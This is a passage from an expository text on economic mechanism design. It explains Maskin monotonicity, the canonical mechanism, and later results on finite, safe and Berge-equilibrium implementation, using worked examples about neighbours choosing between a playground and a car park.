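Before the change, *a* wins with three first places against two each for *b* and *c*. Then voters 6 and 7 move *c* to the bottom of their rankings. Option *a* has fallen in nobody's ranking and has risen past *c* in two, yet *b* now wins by four to three. Any game with an equilibrium that elects *a* before the change still has one that elects *a* after it, when the planner wants *b*. Borda's points system also violates monotonicity. Plurality rule is monotonic when there are only two options.

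A planner whose rule fails monotonicity can sometimes repair it by accepting more outcomes. If the energy authority accepts both oil and nuclear in state 2 of the altered example, its rule becomes monotonic, because it no longer drops oil. Maskin and Sjostrom mention the general version of this repair, which is to look for the smallest monotonic rule that contains the original one. The drawback is that the authority is no longer assured of getting nuclear when it wants nuclear.

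### The surplus optimum with payments

If the playground and the car park are the only outcomes, the neighbours' rule is not monotonic. It chooses the car park when Ana's need is mild and the playground when her need is strong. All three neighbours rank the two options the same way in both cases, so the car park has fallen in nobody's ranking and monotonicity would require the rule to keep choosing it.

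Now let an outcome be an option together with a payment to or from each member, with the payments adding up to zero. The rule selects the option with the largest total value and no payments. Outcomes with payments are still possible, however, and people can rank them. Four of them are worth the following to Ana:

| Outcome | Mild | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Playground, no payment | 3 | 6 |
| Car park, no payment | 0 | 0 |
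| Playground, Ana pays 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Car park, Ana receives 4 | 4 | 4 |

When Ana's need is mild, she would rather have the car park than pay 4 for the playground, but when it is strong, she would rather pay. So when her need goes from mild to strong, the car park without payment falls below the playground with a payment of 4, and the planner may drop the car park. When her need goes from strong to mild, the playground without payment falls below the car park with 4 in compensation, and the planner may drop the playground. Any sum between 3 and 6 would work as well as 4, so the planner doesn't need to know exactly how much Ben and Dan lose from the playground.

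The same reasoning works for any number of members and options. Write $v_i(k,\theta)$ for the value of option *k* to member *i* in state θ. Suppose that *k* has the largest total in θ, and that *k* without payments falls in nobody's ranking on the way to θ′. Take any other option *l*. In θ, member *i* is indifferent between *k* without a payment and *l* with a payment of $v_i(k,\theta) - v_i(l,\theta)$, which may be negative. Since *k* has not fallen, *i* must still like it at least as much as that combination in θ′:

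$$v_i(k,\theta') \ \ge\ v_i(l,\theta') + v_i(k,\theta) - v_i(l,\theta).$$

Rearranged, this means that *k*'s lead over *l* in *i*'s valuation has not shrunk. Adding up over all members gives

$$\sum_i \bigl[v_i(k,\theta') - v_i(l,\theta')\bigr] \ \ge\ \sum_i \bigl[v_i(k,\theta) - v_i(l,\theta)\bigr] \ \ge\ 0.$$

So *k* still has the largest total in θ′, and the rule is monotonic.

Payments matter because they turn a change in the strength of a preference into a change in a ranking. Suppose there is no money, the car park is best, and Ben and Dan then stop caring which option they get. The playground would now please Ana and leave nobody worse off. But the car park now ties with the playground in Ben's and Dan's rankings and has not fallen below it, so a monotonic rule must still list it as best. Maskin and Sjostrom use a general version of this argument, due to Hurwicz and David Schmeidler,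 to show that no monotonic rule can rule out such waste if people may have any ranking, including ties. With money, Ben's change of mind alters his ranking. He used to prefer the car park, worth 2 to him, to the playground with a payment of 1, and now he prefers the playground with the payment.

Because the rule involves no payments in equilibrium, it also avoids the main defect of the Clarke tax, which takes money out of the group. But the members must know one another's valuations, and the planner must be able to offer Ana the playground at a price of 3 or more. If she can raise only 2, the planner could offer her a coin toss between the playground and the car park for a payment of 2. If she judges gambles by their average, the offer is worth −0.5 to her when her need is mild and 1 when it is strong.

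### Who gets the gain

Monotonicity also restricts how the group can share the gain. A planner can attach a fixed payment to each option, such as "if the playground, Ana pays 4", and the proof still holds. In the strong state, an equal division of the gain means that Ana pays 5⅓ and Ben and Dan receive 2⅔ each. Now add a third state, in which the playground is worth 9 to Ana instead of 6. The total gain over the car park rises from 2 to 5, so an equal division requires her to pay 7⅓. But the playground at a price of 5⅓ has not fallen in anyone's ranking, so any game that leads to that price in the strong state also has an equilibrium with that price in the third. A planner can therefore get the surplus optimum in all three states, but not with an equal division of the gain.

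The difficulty arises because the neighbours can only build the playground or not build it. Maskin and Sjostrom consider a buyer and a seller who can trade any amount of a good for money, where the state determines how keen the buyer is and how high the seller's costs are. If the buyer becomes a little keener, she prefers a slightly larger amount at a slightly higher total price. If she becomes less keen, she prefers to buy slightly less and pay less. Either way, she now ranks the old trade below one she did not prefer before, so monotonicity allows the planner to change the price. The exception is when the best outcome is not to trade, since the amount traded cannot fall below zero. That outcome must remain best when the buyer is less keen and the seller's costs are higher.

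Laffont and Maskin worked out the corresponding result for a public good that a group can supply at any level from zero to a fixed maximum. They assumed that each member's utility is a smooth valuation of the good plus money, and allowed a wide range of valuations. They found that, in Nash equilibrium, the payments can depend only on the chosen level and on each member's marginal valuation there, meaning how much he or she would pay for slightly more. A planner can bring about the same levels as under the much stricter standard of dominant strategies, so in this setting, assuming that people know one another's preferences changes only which payments are possible.

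Their result also covers weighted sums. A planner who decides in advance that money matters twice as much to Ana as to the others can double her valuation and maximise the total, which selects the playground even in the mild state. The proof above still works if we multiply each member's inequality by a fixed nonnegative weight.

Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the valuations, which gives more weight to people who would end up with little, violates monotonicity. Suppose that Ana values the playground at 7 and the car park at 1, while Ben and Dan each value the playground at 1 and the car park at 3. The largest sum of logarithms goes with the largest product, so the car park wins by 9 to 7. Now add 9 to both of Ben's values and both of Dan's. This changes none of their choices, with or without payments, because both options gain the same amount, but the playground now wins by 700 to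 144. Monotonicity requires the planner to make the same decision whenever people's rankings are the same. A weight on Ana's money that changed with how badly off she was would have the same problem if her rankings did not reveal the change.

### From working paper to journal

Groves and Ledyard had already built a game for public goods in which every Nash equilibrium is Pareto efficient, and Hurwicz and Schmeidler had done something similar for choices from a finite list. Maskin asked more generally which rules can be implemented in Nash equilibrium. In *Eric S. Maskin*, an autobiographical sketch for the Nobel Foundation, he recalls that he took up the problem under the influence of Hurwicz's work while on a research fellowship at Cambridge University, and struggled with it for most of the year before he saw that monotonicity was the key. He presented the paper at the Econometric Society's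 meeting in Paris in June 1977, where his discussant, Karl Vind, suggested a way to simplify his rather cumbersome mechanism. He wrote up the full results that autumn, during his first term at MIT.

Maskin left the paper unpublished for some twenty years because economists already knew it well as a working paper. *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality* (Maskin, 1999) eventually appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies*, so economists cite the theorem as either 1977 or 1999.

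The paper's main result is a partial converse of the one proved above. With three or more members, every monotonic rule with no veto power has a game that implements it. No veto power means that the rule selects an outcome whenever all members but one rank it top. Maskin's 1977 manuscript did not prove this completely, and Steven Williams, Rafael Repullo and Tatsuyoshi Saijo gave full proofs between 1986 and 1988.

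## From Maskin's mechanism to finite mechanisms

The proof that monotonicity and no veto power are enough, given at least three members, constructs a single game that works for any rule with both properties. Economists call Maskin's game the canonical mechanism. It lets a member object when the others agree on a lie. The mechanism that ignores a lone dissenter has a good equilibrium in every state, but it also has bad ones because a member in that position can't change the outcome.

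In the version that Maskin and Sjostrom present, each of the *n* members names an outcome, a state and a whole number from 1 to *n*. What happens next depends on how far they agree:

1. If everyone names the same outcome *a* and the same state θ, and the social choice rule lists *a* as best in θ, the group gets *a*.
2. If everyone except one member *j* does this, the planner looks at the outcome that *j* named instead. If *j* would like it no better than *a* in state θ, the group gets *j*'s outcome. Otherwise it gets *a*.
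3. In every other case, the planner adds up the numbers and divides by *n*. Member 1 wins if the remainder is 1, member 2 wins if it is 2, and so on, with member *n* winning if there is no remainder. The group gets whatever outcome the winner named.

The last step is a *modulo game*, which any member can win by changing only their own number. If Ana is member 1, and Ben and Dan have chosen 2 and 3, she wins by choosing 2, because the sum is then 7, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3.

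The most important step handles a single objector, *j*. The planner tests *j*'s request against the state that the other members report. If the others are telling the truth, *j* gains nothing from any request that passes the test, but *j* may gain from one if they are lying.

### Ana objects

Suppose Ana's need is mild, but all three neighbours report "strong" and name "playground, no payments". If nobody objects, the group builds the playground, which is worth 3 to Ana. She can instead ask for "car park, and I receive 5", with Ben and Dan paying 2.50 each. The planner grants this request because the playground would be worth 6 to Ana in the reported strong state, so she would lose by the exchange if the report were true. In fact she gains 2, so the false consensus is not an equilibrium.

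| Ana's true need | Says nothing: playground | Objects: car park and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 3 | **5** |
| Strong | **6** | 5 |

The opposite lie fails in the same way. If Ana's need is strong but everyone reports "mild", she asks for the playground at a price of 4, and the planner allows it because she would not want it at that price if her need were mild.

Ben cannot abuse the right to object. When all three truthfully report "strong", he would like the car park, but the planner refuses because, in the reported state, he values the car park more than the playground. He can have the car park only if he also pays at least 2, which leaves him no better off. Ben's and Dan's preferences are the same in both states, so neither of them ever wants anything that passes the test, and only Ana can expose a lie.

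### The proof

The proof has to show that, in the true state θ\*, every outcome the rule lists is an equilibrium outcome and there are no other equilibrium outcomes.

For the first half, take an outcome *a* that the rule lists in θ\*, and let everyone name *a*, θ\* and the number 1. The group then gets *a*. A member who changes only their own message can at most become a lone objector, and the planner grants a lone objector only outcomes that they like no better than *a* in θ\*, so nobody gains by deviating.

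For the second half, take any equilibrium in θ\* and ask how the members' messages agree. Suppose first that they all name *a* and some state θ, which may be false. By objecting, member *j* can get anything in the lower contour set $L_j(a,\theta)$. Since this is an equilibrium, *j* must like nothing in that set better than *a* in the true state, which means that

$$L_j(a,\theta) \subseteq L_j(a,\theta^*) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

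So *a* has fallen in nobody's ranking between θ and θ\*, and monotonicity requires the rule to list it in θ\* as well.

Suppose there is a single objector. Each of the other members could change their message to trigger the modulo game, win it and get any outcome they like. In equilibrium none of them gains by doing so, so each must already have their favourite outcome. All members but one therefore rank the outcome first, and the no-veto-power condition requires the rule to select it. The same argument covers messages that lead straight to the modulo game, where every member could win.

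The proof that monotonicity is necessary showed that a member's menu in equilibrium cannot extend beyond the lower contour set. Maskin's game makes the menu equal to that set, so every member has the best possible chance to expose a lie. This doesn't work with only two members because the planner cannot tell which of them is objecting, so two-member groups need separate conditions.

An equilibrium rules out only gains that one person can make alone. In the strong state, Ben and Dan could agree to report "mild" and name the car park. Ana's best objection is to ask for the playground at a price of 3, and if Ben and Dan share that payment, they get 1.50 each instead of nothing. Either of them could do even better by breaking the agreement, so it is not an equilibrium, but neighbours who trust each other may keep to it.

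### When all but one agree

The no veto power condition holds automatically for the neighbours. If each can pay at most 10, Ana's favourite outcome is the playground with Ben and Dan each paying her 10, while Ben's is the car park with Ana and Dan each paying him 10. No outcome is the favourite of two people, so the condition never applies. Maskin and Sjostrom make the same point about dividing a stock of goods, where members who each want more for themselves will never agree on the best division.

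When there is no money or goods to divide, no veto power can be a real restriction. If Ben and Dan stop caring which option the group builds, the car park is still tied for first in both their rankings, so no veto power requires the rule to list it, as monotonicity did. Borda's points system can also violate the condition. Suppose three voters rank four options, with 4 points for a first place and 1 for a last. One voter puts *a* first and *b* last, and the other two put *b* first and *a* second. Then *a* wins by 10 points to 9, although two of the three voters rank *b* first.

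Some rules can be implemented even though they violate no veto power. For example, the rule that selects every option nobody ranks below the status quo gives each member a veto, but Maskin and Sjostrom show that a mechanism can implement it. Monotonicity alone is not always enough, however, so the exact condition had to lie between Maskin's necessary condition and his sufficient one.

Another of Maskin's examples shows what can go wrong. Three voters choose between *a*, *b* and *c*. The rule lists whichever of *a* and *b* the majority prefers, and also *c* if all three voters rank *c* first. Suppose voters 2 and 3 report a state in which they prefer *a* to *b* and voter 1 ranks *b* first, *a* second and *c* last. The rule lists *a* for that state. Voter 1 may object and ask for *c*, which voter 1 ranks below *a* in the reported state.

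In the true state, however, voter 1 ranks *b* first, *c* second and *a* last, and the other two rank *c* first. Voter 1's menu contains only *a* and *c*, so voter 1 can do no better than *c*, and the other two already get their favourite. The result is therefore an equilibrium with outcome *c*, which the rule does not select because voter 1 prefers *b*.

The remedy is to take *c* off voter 1's menu. In general, call an outcome in $L_j(a,\theta)$ *awkward* for member *j* if there is a state in which it is *j*'s favourite in that set and everyone else's favourite overall, but the rule doesn't list it. No mechanism that implements the rule can let *j* obtain an awkward outcome from the equilibrium that gives *a* in θ. Write $C_j(a,\theta)$ for what remains of the set without its awkward outcomes. The rule must then satisfy a stronger form of monotonicity:

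$$a \in F(\theta) \ \text{ and } \ C_i(a,\theta) \subseteq L_i(a,\theta') \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad a \in F(\theta').$$

If there are at least three members and each may have any strict ranking, this condition is necessary and sufficient for Nash implementation. Vladimir Danilov published an equivalent version in 1992.

When some rankings are impossible, shortening a menu can make other outcomes awkward, because an outcome can more easily be the best item on a shorter menu. John Moore and Rafael Repullo found a condition in 1990 that is necessary and sufficient in every case, and Tomas Sjöström showed in 1991 how to check it by repeatedly removing awkward outcomes until none remain.

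Xiong (2022), in *Nash implementation by stochastic mechanisms*, calls this exact condition complicated and hard to interpret, and says that most economists have kept to the pattern of Maskin's theorem. Benoît and Ok (2008), in *Nash implementation without no-veto power*, showed that with three or more members, the simpler condition of monotonicity is both necessary and sufficient if the mechanism can use lotteries or awards outside equilibrium. Bochet had proposed lotteries for the same purpose a year earlier.

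Lotteries help because members who agree on the best outcome prefer it to any gamble between it and something worse. If the planner uses such gambles whenever the members disagree, no disagreement can result in all but one of them getting what they most want, which was the only case that required the no-veto-power condition.

Xiong drops the assumptions behind these results about how members rank the ordinary outcomes. He finds that, for rules with a single best outcome in each state, monotonicity over lotteries needs only one amendment. It applies when the chosen outcome is the worst for some member *i*, so that *i*'s menu can contain only equally bad outcomes. If there is also a state in which *i* is indifferent between all of those outcomes and everyone else ranks all of them first, then every message *i* could send would be part of an equilibrium in that state. The rule has only one best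 outcome there, so *i*'s menu must consist of that outcome alone.

### Objections to the numbers game

These results establish which rules a planner can implement, but most of the proofs rely on a modulo game or an *integer game*. In an integer game, each member names any whole number, and whoever names the highest gets their choice. If members want different things, there is no equilibrium, because anyone can name a higher number. Matthew Jackson objected in 1992 that this is a poor way to exclude bad outcomes. The proofs show that such a game has no equilibrium when members disagree, but not what people will do instead.

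Modulo games have a further problem. The numbers are limited, so members can choose among them at random. An equilibrium in which they do so, called a *mixed-strategy* equilibrium, also counts, but the proof above considers only members who each settle on one message.

Suppose each neighbour can pay at most 10, names their own favourite outcome and picks 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Each of them wins one time in three whatever number they pick, so nobody can do better and this is an equilibrium. When Ana's need is strong, the group still builds the car park two times in three, and whoever wins collects 10 from each of the others. Ben and Dan get 4/3 each on average, compared with nothing in the truthful equilibrium, so they have no reason to help Ana leave this equilibrium.

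A finite set of messages would avoid the endless race for the highest number, but Jackson found a rule for which this always lets in a bad equilibrium. Two members choose among four options, which they rank as follows:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | *a*, *b*, then *c* and *d* tied | *a*, *b*, *d*, *c* | *a* |
| State 2 | *a*, *b*, then *c* and *d* tied | *b*, *a*, then *c* and *d* tied | *c* |

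The rule is monotonic, although in state 2 it oddly picks an outcome that both members rank last. Any mechanism for it must have some pair of messages that gives *a*, the right outcome in state 1. In state 2, member 2 must be able to change *a* into *b*, or *a* would be an equilibrium outcome. Member 1 must then be able to change *b* back into *a*, or *b* would be an equilibrium outcome. These changes can continue indefinitely, and if there are only finitely many messages, they eventually form a cycle. Jackson proved that every finite mechanism that has the right unrandomised equilibria for this rule also has a mixed equilibrium in state 2 that sometimes gives something other than *c*.

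### A finite mechanism with fines

Jackson's example does not involve money. Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues (2022) showed in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* that money and lotteries remove the difficulty. They assume that members value money in the same way whatever else happens, that there are finitely many possible states, and that the rule names one best outcome in each. Under these assumptions, a finite mechanism can implement the rule if and only if the rule is monotonic. Every equilibrium, pure or mixed, gives the right outcome, and nobody pays a fine. The title refers to Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima, whose work in the early 1990s supplied the technique for making members report honestly.

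Each member makes two reports, one of their own preferences and one of everyone's preferences, that is, the state. The planner then draws two members at random, say Ben and then Ana. The planner treats Ben's report of the state as a claim, and Ana's report of her own preferences determines whether she challenges it.

For each claim Ben could make, the planner prepares a menu for Ana. It contains the outcome that the claim calls for and alternatives that she would want only if the claim were false. If Ben claims "strong", her menu could be the playground or the car park with 5. If he claims "mild", it could be the car park or the playground at a price of 4. The planner chooses from the menu for her, using the preferences in her first report, so reporting them truthfully can never hurt her.

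To give her a positive reason to tell the truth, the planner adds lotteries that depend on the first reports. If Ana challenges the claim, or if Ben's and Ana's second reports differ, there is a small chance that the planner sets the menu aside and uses one of these lotteries. The planner designs them so that each member strictly prefers the one that matches their true preferences. Every lottery also includes a penalty, so everyone prefers any ordinary outcome to any of the lotteries.

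The planner then uses fines to check the second reports. If Ana's and Ben's second reports disagree about Ana's preferences, Ana pays a fine. Ben receives it if his second report matches her first report about her preferences, and otherwise he pays a fine too. Each fine is larger than anything a member could gain from a change in the outcome.

Suppose Ana's need is mild and every second report says "strong". Ana can put "mild" in her first report. One time in three, the planner draws her as the member who can challenge, and she then almost always gets the car park with 5 instead of the playground, which is worth only 3 to her. Otherwise the group still builds the playground, so she gains on average. Ben now wants to change his second report to "mild", because matching Ana's first report will earn him her fine. Ana has to change her second report as well to avoid paying. Once all the reports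 say "mild", the group builds the car park and nobody pays.

The general proof has the same structure. If every member's first report is true, the fines make all the second reports true. A member lies in a first report only if that report never affects the result. Everyone's second report must then agree with the liar's, since a disagreement would trigger the lotteries. Either way, all the second reports name the same state. If that state called for the wrong outcome, monotonicity would guarantee a member who gains by challenging it. Challenges make the first reports matter, so all of them would be true, and the second reports would then have to be true too. This is a contradiction, because nobody gains by challenging a true report, so the outcome must be right.

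Chen and colleagues show that each member needs to report only the state when there are at least three members and their possible preferences can occur in any combination. The playground example qualifies because only Ana's preferences vary.

They also give a version for three or more members in which the fines can be as small as the planner likes. It requires the rule to be monotonic even without payments. The neighbours' rule is not, so they would need the original version, with fines of more than 6, because Ana's payoff can change by 6 depending on which option the group builds. Nobody pays in equilibrium, but all three must be able to pay and must believe that the planner would collect the fines.

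### Whether people find the equilibrium

A mechanism with only good equilibria is useful only if its members reach one of them. *Rationalizability* is a weaker standard than Nash equilibrium that does not assume members forecast each other's messages correctly. It allows any message that is a best reply to some belief about the others' messages, provided those messages are also best replies to some belief, and so on. Xiong, in *Rationalizable Implementation of Social Choice Functions*, reports that Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris and Olivier Tercieux found in 2011 that implementation under this standard requires a slightly stricter form of monotonicity. The stricter form is the same as the ordinary one if members are never indifferent. So monotonicity is needed even without assuming correct forecasts.

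Members might also learn to reach an equilibrium by playing repeatedly. In 1972 Hurwicz imagined them adjusting their messages until they reached one. The early evidence was mixed. Maskin and Sjostrom cite a 1986 result by James Jordan that such adjustment does not generally settle at the equilibrium in games designed to produce competitive market outcomes. They also report that in repeated laboratory games, players who did not know one another's payoffs seemed more likely to reach a Nash equilibrium than players who did. They suggest this may be because it is too hard to manipulate an opponent whose payoffs are unknown.

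Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, designed a mechanism for players who use a simple learning rule called *regret matching*. After *T* rounds, a player's regret about a message *m′* is the average amount by which it would have beaten the messages the player actually sent:

$$R_i^T(m') = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u_i(m', m_{-i}^t) - u_i(m_i^t, m_{-i}^t)\bigr].$$

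In the next round, the player chooses among the messages with positive regret, each with probability proportional to its regret. A player can do this without knowing anything about the others' preferences.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that if everyone learns in this way, the long-run pattern of play approaches a *correlated equilibrium*, a probability distribution over combinations of messages in which each player, knowing only their own message, has no reason to switch to another. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, but not the other way round, so a planner who wants every correlated equilibrium to be good has more equilibria to consider. Banerjee and colleagues show that monotonicity is still the exact condition, again assuming payments and lotteries.

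They tested their mechanism in a simulation with a seller whose cost was 2 or 8 and a buyer who valued the good at 12 or 20. The rule was to trade one unit at a price of 6 if the cost and value were both low, and at 10 otherwise. The true cost was 8 and the true value was 12, so the right price was 10. If both players falsely reported a cost of 2, the seller would have to sell at 6 and lose 2. The mechanism lets the seller challenge the report by selling half a unit for 3, which loses only 1. A seller whose cost was really 2 would make 4 on the full sale but only 2 on the half, and so would not challenge.

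The simulated players started with random messages and learned to report the truth in about 200 rounds. With the 2022 mechanism, they typically needed 2,500 or more and paid far more in fines. With a third mechanism, based on the work of Abreu and Matsushima, they needed about 5,000. These figures come from one example with one true state, and the players' preferences never changed.

### Outcomes after a mistake

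While the players are still learning, a mechanism produces outcomes that nobody intended. The canonical mechanism also does this if somebody makes a mistake. If Ana's need is strong and she accidentally asks for the car park and 5, the planner grants it and the group gets the wrong outcome.

*Safe implementation* (Gavan and Penta, 2025) adds a second list to the problem. For each state, the list gives the outcomes that the planner would accept if up to *k* members departed from equilibrium. It can also represent limits on what the planner can credibly threaten. A mechanism is safe if it implements the rule and all such departures lead to acceptable outcomes.

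The appendix to an earlier version, *Safe Implementation* (2023), adapts Maskin's game by adding a second test for a lone objector. The planner grants a request only if it is also acceptable in the state that the others report. This shortens the menus, so the rule must meet a stricter condition, which Gavan and Penta call *comonotonicity*. An outcome must remain best if it falls in nobody's ranking relative to the outcomes that were *acceptable* in the first state, even if it falls relative to other outcomes. The list of acceptable outcomes must satisfy a similar condition. With at least three members and a suitable form of no veto power, comonotonicity is enough to protect against mistakes by fewer than half the members.

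In one of their examples, a competition authority wants to open three national markets to competition unless demand in the third country is low. It can do this if it is allowed to threaten to let the third country's indebted firm go bankrupt and split its market between the other two. If that threat is politically impossible when demand is low or medium, the authority also has to leave the markets closed when demand is high.

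The neighbours' rule can fail in the same way. Suppose they would accept only the playground, with any payments, when Ana's need is strong. An objector could then ask only for different payments, and everyone ranks those the same way in both states. Ana could not expose a false report of "strong", so no safe mechanism can give the car park in the mild state.

Gavan and Penta prove more generally that if a rule names one best outcome in each state, and the planner will accept no other outcome after a mistake, the rule must choose the same outcome in every state. But in many economic settings the planner can come as close to this standard as they like. The neighbours can do so with a lottery. Suppose that if Ana objects to "strong", she gets a one per cent chance of the car park with 5, and otherwise the group builds the playground as before. If the report is true, objecting lowers her average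 payoff from 6 to 5.99. If it is false, objecting raises it from 3 to 3.02, although a gain that small may not be enough to make her object.

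## Since 1978: rules that reduce to one person's choice

A planner with three or more members can implement any rule that satisfies monotonicity and no veto power, but few such rules may be worth having. If members may rank the options in any order and no money changes hands, a planner who also wants efficient results is often left with only rules that always pick one fixed member's favourite. If that member is Ana, the rule is easy to implement because she needs no incentive to choose what she likes best, but it gives the group the wrong outcome when her need is mild.

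### Two people

Schmeidler and Hurwicz (1978), in *Construction of Outcome Functions Guaranteeing Existence and Pareto Optimality of Nash Equilibria*, asked whether a game without a dictator can have an equilibrium for every combination of rankings and never have an inefficient one. For two people who may have any ranking without ties, no such game exists. This holds even for *weak* Pareto efficiency, which rules out an outcome only if everyone prefers the same alternative.

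Maskin and Sjostrom give a short proof, which Maskin's fuel game helps to explain. Suppose Alice plays Top and Bob plays Right, so they get coal. Alice can change the outcome only to gas, and Bob only to oil. If both rank nuclear power first and coal second, neither wants to switch, so they get coal although both prefer nuclear power. Maskin's example avoids this problem only because neither of its two states contains those rankings.

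If every ranking is possible, an efficient game must have no such traps. So for each outcome, one of the two people must be able to get it whatever the other does. Otherwise Alice would have a message that stops Bob from getting it, Bob would have one that stops Alice, and together those messages would make a trap. If Alice could always get gas and Bob could always get oil, the game would have no equilibrium when Alice ranks gas first and Bob ranks oil first, because one of them would always want to switch. The same person must therefore be able to get every outcome, which makes that person a dictator.

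A planner with only two people also has trouble punishing lies. If Alice sends her message for state 1 and Bob sends his for state 2, either could be at fault, so a single outcome must deter both. It must be no better for Alice in state 2 than what she would get by reporting state 2, and no better for Bob in state 1 than what he would get by reporting state 1. In the fuel game, that outcome is coal, because Alice prefers gas to coal in state 2 and Bob prefers oil to coal in state 1. When people have goods to divide, the planner can punish both by giving them nothing. With unrestricted rankings, there may be no outcome that is bad enough for both.

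Money helps only if the planner uses it correctly. Suppose Dan moves away and Ben alone values the car park at 4. The rule calls for the car park in the mild state and the playground in the strong state, with no payments in either. If Ana reports "strong" and Ben reports "mild", the punishment must leave Ana with no more than 0 when her need is mild, since the car park gives her 0. It must also leave Ben with no more than 0, since the playground gives him 0. But if one receives whatever the other pays, their payoffs in the mild state add up to 3 with the playground or 4 with the car park, so at least one of them gets more than 0. The planner can solve this by having Ana pay Ben 4 for the playground. Ben then gets 4 in both states, and the car park without payment is enough to punish either of them. This amounts to letting Ana choose, with a price of 4 on the playground.

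### Two people on a line

Schmeidler and Hurwicz's theorem allows any strict ranking, which is unrealistic when the options have a natural order, such as tax rates or places along a road. *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026) studies two people who must choose a point between 0 and 1, and whose liking for a point changes gradually along the line. In a continuous game, a small change in a message makes only a small change in the outcome. The paper proves that if such a game implements an efficient rule in Nash equilibrium, the rule is dictatorial.

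The argument is similar to the one for the fuel game. If neither person can reach some point, continuity means that neither can reach the points just around it. Both could then strongly prefer outcomes in that small region and still be stuck elsewhere. The result does not cover games in which a tiny change in a message can make the outcome jump.

Echenique and Núñez avoid the problem by having the two people move in turn. They measure a person's satisfaction with a point by the share of the line that the person likes no better than that point. They define a fair compromise as the point at which the less satisfied person is as satisfied as possible. If Alice's ideal point is 0, Bob's is 1, and each prefers points closer to their ideal, the compromise is 1/2.

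In their game, Alice offers a set of points. Bob can pick one of them, or refuse and offer a set at least as large, from which Alice must pick. If Alice offers everything from 0 to 0.4, Bob refuses and offers everything from 0.6 to 1, and Alice picks 0.6. Her best offer is everything from 0 to 0.5. Bob can't get a point above 0.5 by refusing, so he picks 0.5.

No game can implement this compromise in Nash equilibrium, because the rule is not monotonic. If Bob's ideal point moves from 1 to 1/2, then 1/2 does not fall in anyone's ranking, but the compromise moves from 1/2 to 1/3. The game of offers works only if Alice and Bob expect each other to act sensibly at every later step, which is a stronger assumption than Nash equilibrium requires.

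The compromise is also not the utilitarian optimum, and it depends on how the designer measures the line. By giving some stretches more weight than others, the designer can make any efficient point other than the two people's favourites the compromise.

### Rules with one best outcome

Larger groups face a similar limit if the planner insists on a single best outcome in each state. Suppose there are finitely many options, members may rank them in any strict order, and the rule picks at least three different options across the states. Then any rule that a game can implement in Nash equilibrium always picks one fixed member's favourite among the options that can win. Maskin and Sjostrom credit this theorem to Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite in 1977, and to two papers published in 1979.

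The proof shows that such a rule must be strategy-proof and then applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. The garden example illustrates the first step. Ana ranks the playground first, the garden second and the car park last. Suppose the rule picks the car park if she reports this ranking, but the garden if she falsely puts the garden first.

A third possible ranking for Ana puts the garden first, the car park second and the playground last. Compared with her true ranking, the car park has not fallen, so monotonicity requires the rule to pick it. Compared with her false ranking, the garden has not fallen, so the rule must pick that too. The rule can pick only one, so Ana's lie cannot have worked.

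Allowing ties in members' rankings restricts these rules further. A monotonic rule that picks one outcome per state must then pick the same outcome in every state. Suppose it picked *a* in one state and *b* in another. In a state where everyone ranks *a* and *b* equal first, neither has fallen in anyone's ranking, so the rule would have to pick both, but it can pick only one.

### Naming someone else to decide

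A group of three or more can avoid a dictator if its rule may list several outcomes as best. The weak Pareto rule lists an outcome unless there is another outcome that everyone strictly prefers. It satisfies monotonicity and no veto power, so Maskin's canonical mechanism implements it.

Without payments, though, the rule doesn't narrow the neighbours' choice. It lists both options in both states, because Ana prefers the playground and the other two prefer the car park. With payments, it excludes any option with less than the largest total, because switching to a better one creates a gain that payments could spread over everyone. This leaves the surplus optimum with every possible division of the money, so the planner gets the right option but has no control over who pays.

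Maskin's *king-maker rule* is simpler. One member, the king-maker, names another member to decide. The possible outcomes are therefore the favourites of everyone except the king-maker. The rule is efficient, because the person who decides cannot do better than their own favourite, and it has no dictator, because no single member's favourite always wins. It needs at least three members, because with two the king-maker could only name the other member, who would then be a dictator.

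Suppose Ben is the king-maker. Ana and Dan each write down an option, and the group builds the one written by the person Ben names. If he names Dan, who writes "car park", the group builds the car park. It is also an equilibrium for Ben to name Ana and for both Ana and Dan to write "playground". Ben gains nothing by switching to Dan, and Dan's message has no effect because Ben has not named him. Both options are therefore equilibrium outcomes in both states, as the rule requires. The same person is not always in charge under this rule, but the group still builds one person's favourite, and Ana's need does not affect whose favourite that is.

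### When members act for one another

In all these games, people pursue their own payoffs. Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026), in *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, ask whether a planner could do better with people who act for one another. They use *Berge equilibrium*, from a 1957 book by Claude Berge. In a Berge equilibrium, no member would get a better outcome if the others changed their messages, even together.

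This works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player does the best they can for the other by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is the Berge equilibrium.

Berge equilibrium, however, works badly as a basis for designing rules. Savva and colleagues prove that if members may have any strict ranking, every weakly efficient rule implementable in Berge equilibrium is dictatorial, however large the group, which excludes even the king-maker rule.

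To see why, let Ben be the king-maker again, so that the rule lists both options. Suppose some game implements the rule. One of its Berge equilibria gives the car park. If Ana sends her message from that equilibrium, nothing Ben and Dan send can get her the playground, because in a Berge equilibrium they already do the best they can for her. The group therefore builds the car park whenever she sends that message.

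Another equilibrium gives the playground, so by the same reasoning, the group builds the playground whenever Ben sends his message from that equilibrium. But Ana and Ben can send these two messages at the same time, and the group cannot build both projects.

The general proof extends this idea. If nobody is a dictator, then for each member there is a state in which the rule lists an outcome, called the member's target, that the member does not rank first. Suppose each member sends their message from the equilibrium that gives their own target, and the result is *w*. Every member ranks *w* no higher than their target in the target's state.

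Suppose every member prefers some outcome *z* to their target. Savva and colleagues construct a new state in which each member ranks everything they preferred to their target first, then *w*, then everything else. The same messages are a Berge equilibrium there, because the others can only get a member outcomes that were no better than that member's target, and *w* is now the best of those. The rule must therefore list *w*. But everyone now prefers *z* to *w*, so the rule would be inefficient, and therefore no such *z* can exist.

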